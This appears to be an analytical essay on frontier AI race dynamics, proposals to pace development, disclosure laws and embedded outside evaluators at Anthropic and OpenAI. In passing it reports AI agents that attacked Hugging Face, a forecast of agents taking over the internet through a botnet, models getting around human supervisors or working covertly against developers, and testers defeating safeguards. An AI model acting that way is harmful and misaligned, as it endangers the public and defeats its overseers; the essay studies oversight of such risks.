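Some company leaders have proposed disclosure as a way to slow the race. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued on 12 September that developers should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. One reason was that progress had become much faster since the summer, which he attributed mainly to AI systems helping to build their successors. He also feared that within six to 12 months, agents like those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He hoped that slowing down, without stopping training, would give developers an extra year or two to make models safe before they reach critical levels of capability.

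Under his plan, each leading company would first give independent evaluators employee-like access to check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Finally, their governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, including China's.

For the first step, developers would have to reveal their training and safety practices to the evaluators. In the race models, the evaluators would observe s, and rivals wouldn't need to learn x. Competitors that can trust each other's precautions have less reason to cut their own. In the earlier example, with capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2 and e at 0.5, A chooses a safety level of 0.6 if there is no agreement, and the payoffs are 0.6 for A and 0.3 for B. If both kept to full safety, A would still win, and the payoffs would rise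 to 1 and 0.5. But B could then cheat by cutting its safety to just under 0.7, which would win it the race and a payoff of almost 0.7. Both teams do better under the agreement, but only if someone can check that B is keeping to it.

The second step would require companies to reveal more, because nobody can limit the speed of progress without measuring it. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* (2026) that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still preferred "pacing" to "pause" as a goal. A limit based on released models would miss the internal ones, which worry Amodei most, and a limit that covered internal models would require companies to tell somebody how capable those are.

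Several critics think the plan mainly serves Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial pressure makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) calls the plan a classic way to raise rivals' costs, since a rule Anthropic follows voluntarily gives it an advantage only if the state imposes the rule on everyone else. The newspaper also objects that Amodei doesn't explain how he arrived at his forecast about the botnet. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* adds that heavy regulation would hurt new companies most, because they have less money to comply.

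These objections are reasonable, but Anthropic's interest in the plan doesn't show that the plan would fail to reduce risk. In the example, A gains 0.4 from a verified agreement and B gains 0.2, so both are better off, though the leader benefits more. But the example leaves out one way an agreement could hurt B. In the 2013 model, the more capable team wins anyway, so B gives up nothing by agreeing. Real developers overtake each other every few weeks, and a speed limit could keep the laggard behind for longer.

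The plan could also break US antitrust law. Holland & Knight, an American law firm, warns that a court could treat an agreement to slow down as a deal between competitors to restrict output, which the Sherman Act prohibits. An existing exemption for joint research gives only partial protection. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Amodei asked for a waiver that would let the companies discuss joint limits. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed versions of his proposal within hours, so the companies' leaders were at least willing to say they wanted to coordinate.

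Governments were less willing. Alberto reports that Trump rejected a slowdown and that the Global Times, a Chinese newspaper, described the plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI development. Amodei does want to preserve the American lead. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* explains that he supports restrictions on sales of advanced chips to China and measures against distillation.

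The race models suggest why China might refuse. When e is 1, a laggard gets nothing if the leader succeeds, however safely, so it has no reason to help make the leader's success safer. *The IAEA Solution*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes a possible way round this, in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return. When winning is very valuable, the arrangement works only if the gap between them is within certain sizes. Amodei's plan emphasizes preventing technology transfers more than offering them, although he welcomed the incident hotline that the United States and China agreed to in September.

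In November, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation based on five principles in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Three cover risk assessment, audits and evaluators. The other two are a speed limit to prevent AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement, and pacing in general. He also defended Anthropic's strategy of leading the market to pull rivals towards better practices, which he calls a race to the top, but conceded that a company that is ahead also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi calls this a poor trade-off if even Anthropic's precautions are inadequate, and notes that by Amodei's own account a company can set an example from second place.

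### A common limit on perplexity

Pachocki's proposal comes closer to supplying the measure that Amodei's second step lacks. He published the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models and asked developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements. They would promise not to exceed it until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a specific milestone, such as a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. He also wants developers to agree on how to test models near the limit before anyone uses them, including inside the company.

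He prefers perplexity because it has tracked the appearance of new abilities from GPT-2 to recent results in mathematics, while ordinary benchmarks become useless after a few years. It also works the same way whether people or AI systems made the improvement. Mowshowitz quotes an anonymous METR employee who thinks perplexity would be a much better basis for a limit than computing power, because much of the recent progress has come from using computing more efficiently.

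This proposal would require rivals to reveal more than Amodei's first step would. Each developer would have to report how well its base models, including unreleased ones, predict text, and all would have to measure this on comparable data. These figures describe capability, so publishing them would move the industry towards the case in the race models where capability is public. If two developers learned that they were almost level in a decisive race and no limit was in force, both could become less careful. The limit is therefore essential to the proposal, but Pachocki set neither a first limit nor a date, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out.

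Pachocki admits that perplexity doesn't measure any task people care about. A more serious problem for a limit is that perplexity doesn't reflect what models gain from later training. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, even though OpenAI released GPT-5.2 almost three years later and it is far more capable. A company that reached the limit could keep improving its models through reinforcement learning without breaking its promise.

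The lowest possible log-perplexity is also unknown. It can't be zero, because some of any text is unpredictable. If the floor is 0.60, a fall from 0.99 to 0.91 removes about a fifth of the avoidable error, while a fall from 0.76 to 0.68 removes half. If the floor is 0.40, the second fall also removes only about a fifth. Equal steps on OpenAI's chart could therefore represent very different amounts of progress. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which scores. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

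Amodei attributes the acceleration in progress mainly to AI helping to build AI, while Pachocki attributes the steep improvement in OpenAI's scores mostly to long-term investment in research and computing. Pachocki gives automation a smaller part, although he expects it to matter much more as soon as 2027. The cause of the acceleration affects how decisive the race is. At 15 ECI points a year, a developer that is two months ahead leads by 2.5 points. If AI systems made every developer's progress four times as fast, a two-month lead would be 10 points, and each developer would have more to lose by stopping to test.

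Hindustan Times notes that developers normally treat such figures as trade secrets and that only OpenAI's are available so far. Rivals therefore know that OpenAI has an internal model that scores better than GPT-6.2 Astra, but OpenAI doesn't know how their internal models score. Neither race model covers this one-sided disclosure. A rival with a stronger hidden model could use the information to slow down safely, while one that learned it was slightly behind would have a reason to hurry.

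## What governments and outside evaluators can find out

Ranking developers by their best models, released or not, requires access to unreleased models, which very few people outside the companies have. The International AI Safety Report (2025), written by 96 experts, says that "very little is publicly known about internal deployments", meaning companies' use of their own models. In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Stix, Pistillo and colleagues expect companies to use a growing number of their most advanced models only in-house.

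Outsiders can learn about a product on sale without its maker's cooperation, because customers complain, researchers test it, and reporters and rivals look for faults. They have none of these sources for a model that only employees use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) concludes that governments can't reliably tell which models a company uses internally, what those models can do, or whether staff follow the company's own safety rules. It contrasts this with nuclear power, where American inspectors work at the plants and see monitoring data as it comes in, and with medicine, where drug companies submit their trial plans to the regulator before testing begins.

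### What the laws require

Some laws now require developers to report on models they haven't released. The table compares two state laws, the European Union's AI Act with its code of practice for general-purpose models, and a federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It mostly follows Kwon and Casper's January 2026 reading of the texts, although they did not ask the question in the last column.

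| Law | Who receives the information | Unreleased models | When it applies | Would it show who is ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The public gets a safety framework and a report on each release. The state gets confidential summaries of risks from internal use | Covered | Signed September 2025. Summaries every quarter, serious incidents within 15 days | No, because the summaries need not include test results |
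| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same, and large developers must also register with the Department of Financial Services | Covered, if the model has a link to New York | Takes effect January 2027. Summaries every quarter, serious incidents within 72 hours | No, for the same reason |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | EU regulators | Probably covered if used in the EU, but in less detail | Since August 2025. Updates when a model changes materially | Partly, for released models |
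| Federal bill | Department of Energy | Officials could request code, data and weights, but could only block a release | Introduced September 2025 | Possibly, because officials could test the models themselves |

The California and New York laws are the most explicit about internal models. Both make large developers assess the catastrophic risks of using their own models, including the risk that a model gets around its human supervisors. Both require a company to review its assessments before using a model "extensively" in-house, but neither defines "extensively". Officials get a summary written by the company and have no technical means of checking it. Only California's law protects employees who work on safety incidents if they report a concern.

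Even if the summaries included test scores, quarterly reports would be a poor way to rank close rivals. A developer improving by 15 ECI points a year gains about 3.7 points in 90 days, so a company that files at the end of a quarter could gain that much on a rival that filed at the start, only because it filed later. That is more than the roughly 2-point gap between the top two released models in September 2026. A regulator could avoid this problem by requiring every company to report scores on the same tests on the same date, but none of these laws requires this.

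The EU's rules are harder to interpret. The AI Act applies to systems that a company puts into service "for own use", which seems to include internal use. Kwon and Casper argue that the Act also covers the model underlying such a system. They rely on Recital 97, an explanatory passage that treats a model as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. But recitals are not binding on their own, as Stix and colleagues point out about a different recital. On a narrower reading, a developer that never sells a model has to give regulators little more than a general description of its safety procedures and reports of serious incidents. The Act might not cover a company at all if its staff use the model only in California.

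The federal bill would give officials much more information, since they could run a model themselves once they had its weights. But Kwon and Casper see a circular problem. To establish that the law applies, officials need to know how much computing a company uses or what its models can do, and they can't demand that information until they have established that the law applies. This matters more for an obscure company than for OpenAI or Anthropic, which officials already know about. Even with those two, officials might not know which model to ask for. And the bill's main penalty is a ban on release, which wouldn't affect a company that wants to keep its model in-house.

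### Proposals for reporting on internal models

The laws require reports but don't specify most of their contents, so *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes questions on capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. A company would explain how its internal models relate to the ones it sells and where their abilities differ. It would also report the internal models' scores on RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, which test research and programming skill, and the share of its in-house computing that goes to them. The usage questions cover which tasks the models do, how long they work without human direction, and how many changes to the training process a human expert reviews.

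Charnock and colleagues propose that a company publish a general account and give the sensitive details to regulators or trusted evaluators. It would report every 90 days, or sooner if its use of internal models changed significantly. To protect trade secrets, it could delay publishing how its models are related and give computing figures only as rough proportions. Charnock and colleagues would keep such figures confidential where necessary, because they worry that a rival might speed up if it learned that a company had moved a large share of its chips to internal research.

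The test scores would be the most useful evidence of who leads, provided that every company used the same test setup. But Charnock and colleagues concede that the best models may be close to the top of both tests, in which case several companies would report nearly the same score. Of the four questions they think companies should answer first, only one is about capability, and it covers how internal models "broadly" differ from public ones. Officials could learn from an honest answer that the public ranking was out of date, but they could rarely tell from a description in words which of two companies was ahead.

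Stix and colleagues want AI companies to tell the government more than they tell the public. Under their proposal, a company would write a system card before its employees start using a new model, and share it with security-cleared staff and a chosen government agency. The agency would also get the results of dangerous-capability tests, the rules on who may use the model, and in some cases a structured argument that the planned use is safe. It could veto certain decisions when the stakes were high enough. The public would get only an outline of the safety arrangements, partly to avoid "undue race dynamics". In return, the government might help the company secure its data centers or obtain electricity.

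A report before each internal deployment would reach officials sooner than a quarterly one, but Kwon and Casper point out that an internal model often has no clear launch date. Engineers retrain it, connect it to new tools and gradually come to depend on it, so a company could disagree in good faith with its regulator about when the deployment began. The 90-day limit in the later proposal partly solves this, because a report is due even if the company thinks nothing important has changed.

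Neither proposal solves the problem of checking whether companies report accurately. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a company could understate what its internal models can do, but they think it would have little incentive to, because regulators could later use the written record against it. That would deter a company only if the models' real capabilities came to light. They did not estimate the cost of reporting, but they expect most of it to come at the start, when a company must list its internal models. A developer that already writes system cards would have much of the other material it needs to report.

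### Testing before release

Government testers can rely less on a company's claims because they run the models themselves. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to new models before and after release, according to SC Magazine's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST’s AI Safety Institute*. Its British counterpart had already tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release and shared the results with the US institute. The two companies have also let both governments' testers try to defeat unpublished versions of their safeguards. Charnock and colleagues report that the testers found several ways to do so, and that the companies used these findings to strengthen the safeguards.

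An institute that tests every leading developer's next model could know how those models will rank publicly weeks before anyone else outside the companies. It would learn much less about models that developers don't plan to release. The 2024 agreements were also voluntary, so a company that wanted to hide a strong model could choose not to submit it.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model comes too late. The behavior behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, so a test just before release could not have caught it. Apollo adds that many risks depend on how a company supervises its models, which testers can't judge from the model alone. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion, since it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator. But the Hugging Face example supports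 its argument well, because the agents ran mostly on an internal research model.

The one precedent for comparing internal models across companies is a risk report METR published in May 2026, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models. Charnock and colleagues describe the report as the first cross-company assessment of the risks of internal deployment. METR was studying risk, not ranking the companies, but probably few other outsiders have been in a better position to rank them.

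### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer for weeks or months, with access like an employee's. Amodei promised such access in September 2026, and Altman said OpenAI would match it. The White House accord that six companies signed later that month also included independent evaluation but did not specify how it should work.

AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September, had over 100 signatories at publication, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The signatories want evaluators to have full editorial control and to take no payment that depends on their findings. They want each company to embed several organizations, so that readers can see where the organizations disagree. They also want evaluators to be able to speak to the board and to publish their evidence after a time-limited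 redaction process that protects only critical interests such as security and privacy. Under their conditions, evaluators would also have protection from retaliatory lawsuits and the same access as senior employees who do similar work.

Anthropic came fairly close to these terms with METR. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had received company hardware, office space and access to internal tools. They can publish without approval, although Anthropic can redact material such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't make everything public because some information would help malicious people or, "like compute or training information", is commercially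 sensitive.

Other evaluators get less access than METR, the only organization in the top tier of Anthropic's three-tier system, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Middle-tier evaluators see less but can also publish without approval. Bottom-tier evaluators, such as the biosafety group SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need permission to publish. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Unlike those examiners, whom a bank can't dismiss, METR is at Anthropic by invitation.

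On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo will work inside the company for four months and publish two reports. They will have access to unreleased models, earlier versions saved during training, and relevant training data, and will look for signs that models work covertly against their developer. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but it can't request redactions merely because a finding is unfavorable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of organizations but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

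Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) is harsher, reporting that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for security, intellectual property or technical reasons, and chooses which employees Apollo may interview. Transluce can see only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed in October. The magazine isn't a neutral critic, because its parent organization has sued OpenAI, but these details come from the announcements.

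One of Apollo's terms would make it particularly hard for Apollo to publish which developer is ahead. Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer says that a model still in training already beats every released one. If OpenAI declined to confirm this and Apollo had no access to the model, readers would learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and how this limited Apollo's conclusions.

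### Disputes over what evaluators may publish

Anthropic and OpenAI promised evaluators more editorial freedom in public than they first offered in private, if the sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* are right. In September Amodei wrote that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. Two unnamed people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators published because they feared evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. By 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed, according to one of the sources.

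Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic told Reuters that it did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had previously worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. With new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports. OpenAI said it sought only the redaction of confidential information, not approval over full reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether the redactions were major. Reuters also saw a contract that barred an evaluation firm from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. The contract is firmer evidence than the anonymous accounts, although such clauses are common in the technology industry. A week later, Anthropic announced terms for METR that were looser than those Reuters had described.

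To prevent leaks, the companies were considering barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. METR, which now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, would then need separate teams. If those teams could not share what they saw, nobody at METR could compare the two companies' internal models to rank them.

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows what can happen without settled terms. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. OpenAI redacted nonpublic information from their report, and METR and Redwood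 changed its structure, emphasis and tone after comments from the company. They said that, apart from the redactions, they had cut nothing that mattered to their conclusions.

Both organizations defended the report and spoke well of the access they eventually got. But they admitted that their worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced how they wrote and redacted it. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI who signed the open letter, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". An evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to avoid offending the company, even if the company never threatens anyone.

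### What METR could reveal about Anthropic

The most detailed outside account yet of a developer's unreleased models is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over about 11 weeks, METR studied internal data and interviewed staff to find out whether Anthropic was improving its models faster and how much of any speedup was due to AI. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, according to a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He described the assessment as separate from the embedded evaluators' work, and its terms were different. Anthropic could redact any nonpublic information, and METR could disclose only that there were redactions and whether they mattered.

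METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models: Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. Outsiders rarely get such dates, which they can later use to work out how long the company held each model back.

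Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers speed up. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing the exact causes of the speedup would show rivals how to reproduce it and so worsen the risks METR was worried about.

Zvi writes that the findings still led many people to expect faster progress than they had before, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Readers who couldn't check the evidence were evidently willing to trust METR's judgment. That trust depends on METR's independence from the developers, and donations fund its work.

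The assessment also compares Anthropic only with its own past. No outsider has published a similar figure for OpenAI or Google, so nobody can tell from the assessment whether Anthropic is improving faster than they are, let alone whether it is ahead.

A companion review lets readers compare a public report with its confidential version. In August Anthropic published a risk report and gave METR a more detailed private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low. It adds that the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration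 that was occurring".

According to the consultant Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the public report described AI as speeding up Anthropic's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while the company's central estimate in the private version was just under 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true value could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. A reader of the public report would have thought the company further from doubling its speed than a reader of the private one would, though the difference is small and both versions could be honest summaries of the same uncertain evidence.

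### Confidential or public reporting

That example supports confidential reporting, because companies tell officials and evaluators things they won't publish. An official who knew that one developer had a much stronger model for cyberattacks could warn hospitals and power companies to fix their software, without naming the developer or telling its rivals how far behind they were. Keeping the lead private would be useful if visible leads do make a race more dangerous. Companies may also examine themselves more honestly in private. Charnock and colleagues cite METR's concern that a duty to publish could discourage a developer from looking for problems it would have to disclose.

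But officials can use the information only if they understand it. METR had specialists, internal data and 11 weeks, and was still very uncertain how to interpret much of the evidence. A state office that receives a few pages from each company every quarter would have much less to work with. Governments could hire more specialists, but they would have to compete with the companies, which pay far more.

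The reports also become harder to keep secret as more people read them. California's law lets officials pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, and New York's has a similar provision. A leak might be a single remark, such as that Anthropic is far ahead. That would give rivals a reason to hurry but no evidence to check whether it was true.

Governments, like evaluators, risk capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the company it supervises. Under the bargain Stix and colleagues suggest, an agency might supply a developer with energy and physical protection while deciding whether the developer's models were safe to use. The agency would then have invested in the company's success. If the agency's information was secret, voters and journalists could not tell whether a lenient decision was reasonable.

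Public disclosure avoids some of these problems because many people can check a published claim and no single reader has to be trustworthy. The signatories of the open letter want embedded evaluation to add to public transparency, not replace it. But rivals and criminals can also read what is published, which matters most for details of safeguards. Charnock and colleagues also note that a company might point to a competitor's weaker precautions to justify its own.

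Publishing after a delay could reduce the conflict. For example, developers could give regulators the test scores of their internal models immediately and publish them six months later. The leader on the ECI would probably have changed several times by then, so rivals would usually learn little about their current position. The main exception would be a developer with a lead of more than six months, since even its old scores would show rivals that they were behind. The scores would not reveal how the companies had trained the models, but outsiders could use them to check whether a company had told the truth and whether the developer with the best public model at the time had really been ahead.
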